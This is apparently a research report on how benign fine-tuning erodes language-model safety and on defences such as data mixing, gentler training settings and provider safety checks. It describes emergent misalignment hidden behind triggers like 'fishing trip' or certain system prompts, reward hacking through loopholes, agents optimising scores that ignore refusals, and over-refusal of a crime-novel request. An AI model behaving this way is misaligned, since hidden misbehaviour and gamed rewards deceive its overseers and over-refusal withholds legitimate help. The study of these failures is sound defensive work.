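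That makes over-refusal a concern, and the study's main measures, harmful answers and task accuracy, can't detect it. In one case, the researchers count it as a failure that Llama agreed to help write a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that a reasonable request.

More safety data didn't always help either. After training on school mathematics, Llama's failure rate on one safety test rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the share of generated safety examples went from 10% to 30%. Fang's group suggest that too much extra data shifts the model away from its original behavior. Whatever the cause, a platform can't assume that adding more safety data will make a model safer.

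### Five defenses against emergent misalignment

The experiments so far are about lost refusals. Training on flawed examples can also cause a different problem, broad bad behavior known as emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fine-tuning service could prevent it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, one containing insecure code and the others containing subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. They then asked the model general questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence.

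They compared five defenses. The KL penalty adds a cost for moving away from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the usual loss on the customer's file, θ<sub>0</sub> is the original model, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the new model's word probabilities differ from the original's on that file. LDIFS is similar but penalizes changes in the model's internal activations.

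In the persona-vector method, researchers first find the average difference between the model's activations when it is instructed to be evil and when it is instructed to be helpful. They add this "evil" vector to the activations during training and remove it afterward. Because the vector already accounts for the bad behavior in the examples, training builds less of that behavior into the weights. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with an instruction. Every training example includes "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and the finished model is used without that instruction.

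The last defense is mixing. Here the extra data were ordinary harmless conversations from a public dataset called WildGuardMix, with no special emphasis on refusals. Besides random samples, the researchers tried choosing the examples that best distinguish a good model from a bad one. They deliberately trained several misaligned models and gave each candidate example *d* a score:

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

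*L*<sub>aligned</sub> is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, *L̄*<sub>mis</sub> is the average for the misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from distorting the ranking. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. Answers that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give score high, so training on them counteracts misalignment. None of the misaligned models had seen the customer's dataset, because a real service wouldn't have it in advance.

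Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which misaligned models rarely give. Training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered out refusals by searching for words like "sorry" and "cannot".

To check for side effects, the researchers also trained the model on harmless tasks. In one, the plus and times signs swapped meanings. In another, the model read questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model. The columns for misaligned and incoherent answers show averages over the four flawed datasets.

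| Defense | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Correct, swapped signs | Correct, Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 43.0 |
| Random mixing, 5% extra data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
| Selected mixing, 5% extra data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

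The KL penalty looks excellent except when the model has to learn something that contradicts its earlier training, such as that plus means times. The original model is almost certain of the ordinary answer, so learning the new rule requires a large change, which the penalty discourages too strongly. The model did fine on Faroese, which was unfamiliar but didn't contradict anything it had learned. A house style for furniture questions is probably more like Faroese in this respect. Still, a provider can't rule out customers with odd tasks, and weakening the penalty doesn't solve this, because at a tenth of the strength, 14.9% of answers were misaligned.

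SafeGrad avoids this difficulty by comparing the new model with the original only on the safety examples, so the model can change as much as the customer's task requires.

Persona vectors had the best results on the flawed datasets but failed in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying answers and receiving scores for them. On school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model normally improved from 66% to 91%. With the vector at the strength used in the table, its accuracy fell to 38%, perhaps because a model steered toward evil produces few good answers to learn from. The model reached 88% with the KL penalty and 91% with either 5% mixing or inoculation.

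Kaczér and colleagues call random mixing's effect on misalignment mediocre, which seems a little harsh for a fall from 18.8% to 2.2%. Its weakest result was on medical advice, where 4.4% of answers were still misaligned. The larger problem was coherence, as the results for different amounts of extra data show:

| Extra data | Random: misaligned | Random: incoherent | Selected: misaligned | Selected: incoherent |
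|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 13.4 |

The incoherence probably comes from training on text that other models wrote. When the researchers kept the same kind of random prompts but had the original Qwen write the answers, the rate of incoherent answers at 20% extra data fell from 29.6% to 14.5%. This is another reason for a platform to generate its own examples, as Fang's group did.

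Selection mattered less in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. With 5% extra data, misaligned answers fell from 30.3% to 5.2% with random examples and 4.5% with selected ones, and selection didn't improve coherence. Reducing misaligned answers to 0.3% with selected examples took 50% extra data. The scores for both model sizes come from single training runs, so small differences between methods may be noise, but the large effect of adding any good data is much safer to rely on.

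Adding 5% more examples raises the training cost by only about 5%. The researchers estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates once would take 0.7 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with about 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning jobs. But these examples were meant to prevent emergent misalignment, and the researchers didn't measure whether they also preserve refusals. A careful service would want to include examples for both purposes.

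### The dose in Amazon's recipes

Amazon's Nova Forge is one of the few commercial services with published mixing recipes. In AWS's sample recipe for text on Nova 1.0, half the mix is the customer's data and half is Amazon's. One percent of Amazon's half is "responsible AI" data, so safety examples are 0.5% of the whole. The Nova 2.0 text recipe has two such categories, together making up 1.5% of Amazon's half, or 0.75% of the whole. For training that includes images and video, the share is 1.5% in the Nova 1.0 recipe, and the Nova 2.0 recipe lists no safety category.

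If the percentages refer to the number of examples, the furniture shop's four hundred exchanges would come with four safety examples on Nova 1.0 and six on Nova 2.0.

The table compares these recipes with the amounts that researchers have tested. Kaczér's study is missing because its extra data were not safety examples.

| Recipe or study | Safety examples per 100 customer or task examples | Share of the whole mix |
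|---|---|---|
| Nova 2.0, multimodal | None listed | None listed |
| Nova 1.0, text | 1 | 0.5% |
| Nova 2.0, text | 1.5 | 0.75% |
| Nova 1.0, multimodal | 3 | 1.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, substantial benefit | 2.5 to 5 | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Yi and colleagues | 10 | 9% |
| Fang and colleagues | 11 | 10% |

Amazon's text recipes are at the low end for safety data, but they may still work. Zhang's group cut Llama's harmful answers by more than half with one safety example per 100 when the examples came from Aegis. Amazon also takes its data from the sets it used to fine-tune Nova, and OLMo2's results suggest that a model's original safety data work well. The rest of the half that Amazon supplies is largely conversations and instructions. Similar data reduced emergent misalignment in Kaczér's experiments, where the largest amount added was only half the size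 of the customer's file.

Other differences make the comparison less favorable. AWS describes its safety category only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how many of the examples are refusals or how good the examples are. A percentage also adds few safety examples to a small file. Zhang's group added roughly 70 to 100 to files of 7,000 to 10,000, or about 1 percent. AWS recommends thousands of examples for a job, but a small business might have only 400. One percent of that is four safety examples, which could hardly cover as many kinds of harm. A minimum number of safety examples would protect the business better than a percentage.

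The model a customer starts from matters even more. AWS advises customers who want to keep a model's general abilities to mix in Amazon's data and start from a version of Nova that hasn't reached the final training stage, which includes the safety training. A customer who does this and copies the sample percentages would be relying on 0.5% of the mix to teach the model to refuse harmful requests in the first place. Bianchi's experiment also started from models without safety training, and harmfulness had only begun to fall when 100 safety examples were mixed with 20,000 others, which is the same 0.5%.

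Many customers won't use the recipe anyway. Mixing happens only if the customer adds a block of settings to the configuration file, and AWS advises those who care only about their own task to train without it. Customers who do so start from the finished, safety-trained model, which gives some protection. But other safety-trained models have refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning without safety examples. Amazon hasn't published tests showing whether this happens to Nova, or whether the filter on Nova's answers catches any harmful ones that result.

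### Gone, or just out of sight?

Most of these studies measure success with fixed lists of test questions. A model could do well on those questions and still behave badly in situations that resemble its training data.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 80% were ordinary recipes without fish and 20% were fish recipes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were. The misbehavior now depended on the subject, and a tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

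Mixing insecure code with good conversations had a similar but stronger effect. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0% for a mix with 90% insecure code and, surprisingly, still 22.3% for one with 20%.

Giving the good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing them. A GPT-4o model that trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. The two experiments differed in more than the order of the data, so this is only a hint that repairing a model after training might work better than mixing. Training on 10,000 more conversations would also be expensive for a shop with four hundred examples.

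Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an "evil" instruction looked fine without a system prompt but misbehaved under some harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Customers of a fine-tuning service normally write their own system prompts, so the provider couldn't predict which prompts would bring the behavior back.

Dubiński's group points out that adding Kaczér's selected examples is also a form of mixing, but didn't test it, so nobody knows whether better examples leave less misalignment behind. Kaczér's figures give some reason to doubt that they do. On questions from the same field as the flawed training data, about 36% of answers were misaligned both with no defense and with the selected examples mixed in. Kaczér's group counts this as a success, since a defense should let customers teach a model what they want.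 But if a customer didn't know her data were flawed, her model would still give the bad advice.

The evidence for hidden misbehavior comes from training files with plainly bad answers. Models trained on secure code showed almost none, with or without a prompt resembling the training data, so a clean support log probably poses little of this risk. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that keeps refusing harmful requests after mixing also refuses them when they are written in the style of the customer's data. Bianchi's finding about questions and instructions suggests that it might not always. Zhang's group rewrote safety examples to match the format of the customer's task, which lowered Llama's harmful-answer rate from 59.2% to 20.5% with BeaverTails and from 7.5% to 6.1% with Aegis. A platform could do the same for the furniture shop by writing some of the refusal examples as replies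 to shoppers.

If the shop's log contains errors about refund rights, however, adding safety data won't correct them. Twenty extra conversations might stop the chatbot from becoming unpleasant about other things, but until someone fixes the log, the chatbot would keep telling customers that they can't return a broken sofa.

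## Can careful training settings preserve safety without extra data?

Careful training settings can preserve safety to a useful extent, at least in small models. One group trained a Llama model on harmless data with gentler settings and cut its harmful answers by more than two-thirds without hurting its task performance. This approach requires no safety examples and no extra work from the developer. But companies that sell fine-tuning seem to choose their preset values for task performance, and there is little evidence on whether gentler values preserve refusals in large current models.

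### Why large, noisy steps are risky

In its simplest form, one training update looks like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the model's weights after *t* updates, ∇ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for one training example, *B* is the batch size and η is the learning rate.

With a batch size of 8, the furniture shop's four hundred exchanges produce 50 updates per pass, or 150 in three passes. Eight exchanges are a small sample, so if five of them concern the same late delivery, the update will be partly about that delivery. Larger batches average out this randomness, and quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the random part of the gradient. When a graphics card lacks the memory for a large batch, developers often use gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before making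 one update, so that four batches of 8 work like one batch of 32.

A high learning rate enlarges every change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, including unintended ones. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) explain the danger using the "safety basin", a term from earlier research for the region around the original weights in which a model still refuses harmful requests. To see how wide this region is, they added random noise to a model's weights. With enough noise, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, while the quality of its ordinary answers declined only slowly.

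So training can apparently move a model's weights out of the region where it refuses harmful requests while keeping them in the much larger region where it is useful. The training loss doesn't measure that change. Smaller and steadier steps may find weights that suit the shop's task just as well and lie closer to where the model started. This is only a simplified picture of a space with billions of dimensions, but if it is right, gentler settings should help.

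### From 83 harmful answers to 24

Kim's group tested that prediction mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models Qi and colleagues had used, and on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They started with the settings from Qi's study, then varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of passes through the data. They gave gentler runs extra passes so that those runs wouldn't look safe just because the model had learned less.

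The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful-answer rates are percentages of 520 requests, and GPT-4o scored the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

| Training method | Dolly: harmful answers | Dolly: quality | Alpaca: harmful answers | Alpaca: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 15.96 | 4.46 | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.62 | 4.89 | 8.08 | 4.67 |
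| Mixing in safety examples | 4.81 | 4.30 | 9.81 | 4.97 |
| Averaging the weights | 2.70 | 4.33 | 3.08 | 5.38 |

On Dolly, better settings reduced the number of harmful answers from 83 to 24, about as much as adding safety examples did.

More passes over the training data did not necessarily make the model less safe. At the lower of two learning rates, longer training reduced the harmful-answer rate from 15.56% to 8.56%. At the higher learning rate, the harmful-answer rate stayed high throughout. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that going from one pass to three rarely changed the rate much in small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some had lost most of their safety training after a single pass. A platform that wants to protect refusals should therefore consider the learning rate before limiting the number of passes.

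The choice of data mattered even more than the settings. Kim and colleagues also trained the model on ORCA, another public collection of harmless instructions. The model gave no harmful answers after training on 15,000 examples and one after training on 50,000. They checked whether ORCA resembled a safety dataset, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical, too low to explain much. A company that tested its default settings only on ORCA would wrongly conclude that harmless fine-tuning carries no risk.

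The researchers found the best settings by trial and error, apparently using the same 520 requests that they report, which makes the headline result look better than it would on new requests. They also counted answers as refusals if they contained certain phrases, which included "As an" and even "Hello!" GPT-4o's average harm rating also fell, from 1.59 to 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

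The safety improvement also shrank on harder tests. When harmful requests used the kind of elaborate wording people use to get around refusals, the model answered 57.5% of them after ordinary training and 48.9% with the best settings. Its score on harmless requests of similar complexity fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so gentler settings may have made it a little less helpful. On the main test, two other small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3, improved by far more than Llama but still gave harmful answers to 13% and 18% of requests.

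Most of these experiments trained all the weights, but hosted services typically use LoRA. When Kim's group trained the same Llama model on Dolly with LoRA, its rate was 3.72%, lower than with the best settings. A service that uses LoRA may therefore already have most of the benefit, and it isn't clear how much careful settings would add.

### Averaging the weights

Searching for good settings takes many training runs, so Kim's group also proposed a method that works with fixed ones. It keeps a running average of the weights, called an exponential moving average, and updates it after every training step:

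$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the newly trained weights, θ̄<sub>t</sub> is the average, and *m* is the fraction of the old average kept at each step. If a weight starts at 1.00, the first update moves it to 1.20, and *m* is 0.25, the average becomes 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 1.20 = 1.15. If the next update moves the trained weight to 1.30, the average becomes about 1.26.

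This gave the lowest rates in the table, about 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca, without any safety data. The setting of *m* matters a great deal. At 0.01 the rate on Dolly was 10.19%, and at 0.4 it was zero, but the quality of ordinary answers dropped to 3.29. (Kim's description of the experiments gives *m* as 0.1, while the comparison of different values attributes the 2.7% to 0.25.)

Kim and colleagues' explanation, that averaging keeps the model close to the original weights, is less convincing than their result. In their formula, the original's share falls to a quarter after one update and less than a millionth after ten. One pass through Dolly takes hundreds of updates, so the final average would reflect only the last few. If training instead continues from the average each time, every step becomes a quarter smaller, much like using a slightly lower learning rate. Neither version obviously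 explains a fall from 16% to 2.7%, so a platform should reproduce the result before relying on it.

A simpler alternative is to blend the finished model's weights with the original's once, after training. If a weight began at 1.00 and ended at 1.60, an equal blend would set it to 1.30. Kim's group tried this too, and harmful answers fell as the original's share grew, while the quality of ordinary answers stayed fairly steady. The platform could choose the proportions without retraining the model.

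### Restricting the direction of updates

A platform can also penalize movement in particular directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from two versions of the same model, one from before its safety training and one from after. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives what they call the alignment direction. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W_{\perp} \rVert^2$$

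Δ*W*<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the alignment direction were north, the penalty would apply to movement east or west but not north or south.

The researchers trained four models to sort news articles by topic, using files in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The average share of harmful answers was 43.1% after ordinary LoRA training and 7.6% with the penalty, while sorting accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.8%. With clean data, which is closer to the shop's case, there was little harm to prevent, and the penalty lowered Llama-2-7B's share of harmful answers from 2.4% to 1.6%.

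It's also uncertain how much the direction of the weight changes matters. Yang's group point out that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. But random updates were nearly perpendicular too, at 0.008, because almost any two directions are in a space this large. The penalty may therefore work largely by limiting how far the weights move in any direction. However, when Kim's group tried a plain penalty on large weight changes, the harmful-answer rate on Dolly fell only from 15.96% to 14.42%. That may be because direction does matter, or because their penalty was too weak.

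A platform that used AsFT by default wouldn't need to tune λ for every customer, because Yang and colleagues found that any value between 0.1 and 10 worked reasonably well. The platform would need the version of the model from before safety training, which companies have for their own models and makers of open-weight models often publish.

### Rewards instead of examples

Some tasks allow a different kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own answer to a problem, and a program checks it, for example by comparing it with the right number or running the code. Training then makes answers that passed the check more likely. The Amazon study *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that this improves a model's reasoning without weakening its safety.

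The training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x,Y) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where *f* is 1 if answer *Y* to problem *x* is correct and 0 otherwise, and the second term is a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Cho's group show that the ideal solution keeps the lines of reasoning *r* that the original model already used and changes how often it uses each:

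$$p^{*}(r \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\,e^{\,g_x(r)/\beta}$$

Here *g<sub>x</sub>*(*r*) is the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a correct answer. Suppose 90% of the original model's answers to some request are safe, and that safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward. Training then boosts both groups by the same factor, so 90% of the answers are still safe.

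The experiments are better evidence than the proof because the proof treats every request separately. A real model uses the same weights for arithmetic and for harmful requests, so training on one can change its response to the other.

On average, the harmful-answer rate rose by 24.8 percentage points in models trained on examples and fell by 3.2 points in models trained with rewards (reinforcement learning). The results for individual models are less favorable to reinforcement learning. The table combines the study's five safety tests, which contain 1,418 requests in total.

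| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Rewards, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| | Examples (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| | Examples (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewards, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| | Rewards, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rewards, mathematics (GRPO algorithm) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
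| | Rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The average fell only because of the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests to begin with. The other four became slightly more harmful, but an increase of four points is much better than one of 15 or 34.

This comparison is uneven, however, because the example-trained models learned far more. Cho and colleagues used two public models that their makers had trained on large sets of worked reasoning. On a difficult mathematics competition, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved 13% of the problems, the reward-trained version 17%, and the example-trained versions 53% and 60%. The reward-trained model may have stayed safer partly because it changed less.

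Rewards also carry a risk, because a model may learn to satisfy the checking program without doing the task properly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. The furniture shop couldn't easily use this kind of training anyway, because a program can't easily tell whether a reply about a late sofa is accurate, polite and in the shop's style.

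### Slower training on flawed data

Kim's study measured refusals, not emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for emergent misalignment in much larger models. They trained open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and saved copies during training. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment showed. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could have avoided it by stopping earlier and still kept at least 90% of the task skill.

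A copy counted as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code. With 720 answers per model, this test could miss a small effect. Even so, stopping training a fifth of the way through is a simple remedy.

Researchers fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service had no access to copies of the model saved partway through training, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task skill. They tried only this value, so a better one may exist. The result suggests that the default rate was much higher than this task needed.

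Neither approach works as well when the flawed examples are advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and stopping training early never prevented the misalignment while keeping 90% of the task skill. Their test questions were partly about safety and harm, so a model that had learned to give dangerous advice was bound to do badly on them.

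*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its experiments include a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Misalignment generally rose as the model fitted the training data more closely, and different learning schedules made little difference. Continued training can also undo other protections. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a constraint on a model's internal features that held off misalignment for one pass through the training data but failed when training continued.

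Gentler settings, like added safety data, won't correct the shop's errors about refund rights.

### What companies tune their presets for

Whether a preset learning rate is safe depends on the training method. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran about a thousand training jobs on nine Qwen and Llama models, using data from four real business tasks. The best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001, roughly 33 times the best rate for training all the weights (about 0.00003). LoRA's rate controls changes to small added matrices rather than the model's original weights, and these matrices affect the output only after the software multiplies them together and scales the result. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that the gap also depends on how the software sets up those matrices, and that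 it nearly vanishes with one setup.

Copying the low learning rates from Kim's main experiments into a LoRA service would therefore be a mistake, because the model might barely learn. Training all the weights at a rate that suits LoRA is more dangerous, because it could wreck the model.

The gap also limits what companies can conclude about LoRA from the safety research. Yang's group used a LoRA learning rate of 0.00005, a twentieth of the value that worked best for O'Neill's business tasks. Their clean-data result of 2.4% is therefore little evidence of safety for a company that trains at the higher rate.

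Safety doesn't appear among the stated reasons for the presets that companies publish:

- **OpenAI.** In *Finetuning*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a reply that appears to come from its staff describes the defaults as values that its research team found to work well in many uses. It advises anyone looking for better ones to see how different values affect the loss.
- **Qwen Cloud.** Qwen Cloud uses a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 16 and three passes, which it calls "optimized defaults". Customers in its expert mode can enter any positive learning rate and up to 200 passes.
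- **Oracle.** Oracle's *Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning a Model in Generative AI* also gives three passes as the default. Oracle tells customers to check accuracy and loss, then try a larger dataset or other settings until performance improves.
- **Thinking Machines.** Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* offers a formula for a starting learning rate, with a separate multiplier for LoRA. It recommends choosing values that minimize loss or maximize performance on an evaluation.
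- **Amazon.** For LoRA jobs on SageMaker, its service for training models, AWS makes customers choose the learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The learning rate can't exceed 0.0001, but customers can ask for 100 passes.

Amazon's ceiling is the closest of these to a mandatory control. It is a tenth of O'Neill's best LoRA rate, so it probably rules out the most aggressive training, whatever Amazon's reason for setting it.

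Some findings from O'Neill and colleagues suggest that gentler presets would reduce performance only slightly for customers. After about two passes, the models did no better on the business tasks and began to follow general instructions less well, so the usual three passes may be too many. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from training all the weights. But O'Neill and colleagues selected their settings by loss on held-out examples, so some of the settings they recommend could still damage refusals.

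### When a coding agent runs the job

The shop's web developer could also ask a coding agent to run the whole fine-tuning job. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* introduces a "skill" (a package of instructions for coding agents) that lets Claude and similar tools train models with up to 70 billion parameters. The settings and tests in such a package can easily become her defaults.

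Microsoft has published skills of this kind for its Azure cloud service. One of them, *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, is copied in the online directory SkillsMP and contains plenty of sensible advice. Microsoft recommends starting with 200 to 500 good examples, which would suit the shop, and tells the agent to consult a separate file before setting the learning rate, batch size or number of passes. For training on pairs of better and worse answers, Microsoft recommends one or two passes because Azure's default of three can make a model collapse into repeating itself.

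An experimental script can run the entire process. It measures the original model, trains a new one, evaluates it with an AI judge and tries again if the result isn't good enough. If a run fails, another script has a language model choose among seven causes, which include poor data, the wrong settings and a hard task, but not the model having stopped refusing harmful requests.

None of the package's listed scripts is described as testing whether the trained model still refuses harmful requests. One script checks the training file for unsafe content, but the agent is supposed to use it only when Azure has rejected that file. The script can then write a new file without the offending examples. Microsoft recommends trying adversarial prompts after training on pairs of answers, but in a passage about models that break down from overtraining.

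An agent following these instructions will optimize the score it receives. If the chatbot hasn't quite learned the shop's style, the agent may raise the learning rate or add passes, but the score doesn't measure whether the chatbot still refuses harmful requests. Microsoft also warns against automatically choosing the copy saved after the first pass, because later copies can do better on the task. However, Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that an earlier copy can be safer.

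The same agent could also do work that a beginner can't, such as trying several learning rates, comparing the saved copies of the model and keeping records. Since the script already measures the model before and after training, Microsoft could add a set of harmful requests to both measurements, and a set of harmless ones to check for over-refusal. The agent could then look for settings that let the model learn the task and still refuse harmful requests.

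### The price of a gentler default

A lower learning rate requires at most a few extra passes over the developer's four hundred exchanges, which take little compute. Unlike data mixing, it doesn't require the platform to write safety examples or rely on a public dataset that might backfire. The main risk is that the model learns too little and the developer or her agent then raises the rate far more than necessary.

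The platform has to do more work to find good values for each model, but companies already run experiments to choose their presets. Each of O'Neill's thousand jobs produced a model that someone could have tested for refusals as well as loss. If a model learns a task about equally well at several learning rates, which O'Neill's results suggest is common, the platform could choose the rate that preserves the most refusals.

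It is hard to say how much gentler presets would improve safety in the largest models. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, GPT-4o refused 99.0% of the harmful requests both before and after training on secure code. That leaves almost no room for better settings to help, although safeguards inside OpenAI's service may explain part of the result. Gentler presets may help more in free training software, since the clearest damage from harmless data has appeared in small open-weight models.

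## Can an automatic test catch a model that fine-tuning has made unsafe?

An automatic test will nearly always catch a model that has stopped refusing many harmful requests. It is less reliable when a model is close to the pass mark, because a few answers can decide the result. It also can't detect kinds of harm its questions don't cover. OpenAI and Microsoft test customers' models before releasing them, but neither company publishes how many questions it asks or how many harmful answers it allows.

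Safety examples and gentle training settings protect some models much better than others, so a platform has to test the furniture shop's chatbot with questions to find out whether it is still safe.

### The checks at OpenAI and Microsoft

When a training job finishes, OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 categories before the customer can use it. Four cover hate, threats and violence, two cover self-harm, and two cover sexual content. Illicit acts, propaganda and advice have one category each, and the last two cover sensitive and highly sensitive data. Some definitions explain very little. The advice category, for example, covers advice "that violates our policies".

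OpenAI sets a pass mark for each category in advance and blocks a model that does well in 12 categories but badly in one.

A job log that a customer posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that training took 47 minutes and the evaluation began as soon as the new model existed. One part of the evaluation is called "refusals_v3", so OpenAI presumably checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests, as well as whether its ordinary answers are offensive.

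Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and it checks both the data and the model. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the process has three steps:

1. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set level of severity, the job fails.
2. After training, it simulates a conversation with the new model and looks for the same kinds of content in the answers.
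3. If the model produces harmful content at more than an "acceptable rate", Microsoft won't let the customer deploy it and names the categories that failed.

Customers can't change these thresholds, even if they have customized the content filters on their account. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. It keeps only the final verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

In a general description of its safety evaluations, Microsoft says one GPT-4o model generates hostile questions and another labels the risk in each answer, from very low to high. The fine-tuning check uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, so it probably works similarly.

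Microsoft evidently still runs safety evaluations on fine-tuned models. The description of the fine-tuning check names the older models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but Microsoft says in a newer guide that customers who pause a job get a usable copy of the model only when "safety evaluations are complete".

One of Microsoft's reasons for the two checks, which it announced along with fine-tuning for GPT-4, was to stop "bad actors" from adapting powerful models. That may explain why Microsoft tells customers in its failure messages to fix or review their data. If a harmless file had weakened a model's refusals, the customer would find nothing wrong in the data.

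### Services that leave testing to the customer

Google makes evaluation optional. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains that customers can add an automatic evaluation to the job's settings and decide what it measures. Google's example measures fluency. The feature is still in preview, and Google Cloud charges extra for it. Google also offers filters that screen a model's answers while it is in use, and Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* explains that customers set the filters' thresholds. Neither guide mentions a safety test that every tuned model must pass, though Google may run checks that it doesn't describe.

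Together AI, a company that hosts and fine-tunes open-weight models, checks whether the training file has the right format. Its *Fine-tuning quickstart* shows an example error message reporting that a message on line 7 lacks a "role" field. The guide describes no check on the file's content or the finished model's behavior. The customer can deploy the model as soon as the fine-tuning job ends.

The guide ends with an optional comparison between the new model and the original, but it measures only accuracy on the customer's task. Together AI doesn't keep every original model running for general use, so the customer may have to start a private copy and pay for it by the minute. Few developers with only an afternoon will do this to look for a problem they have never heard of.

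Thinking Machines Lab offers another such service. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) disclaim all responsibility to customers for the models they fine-tune. The company reserves the right to monitor how people use the service but accepts no obligation to do so.

OpenAI has published the most detail about a compulsory test, but there will soon be no new models to test. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even existing customers will be unable to start fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

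### Would the same model pass twice?

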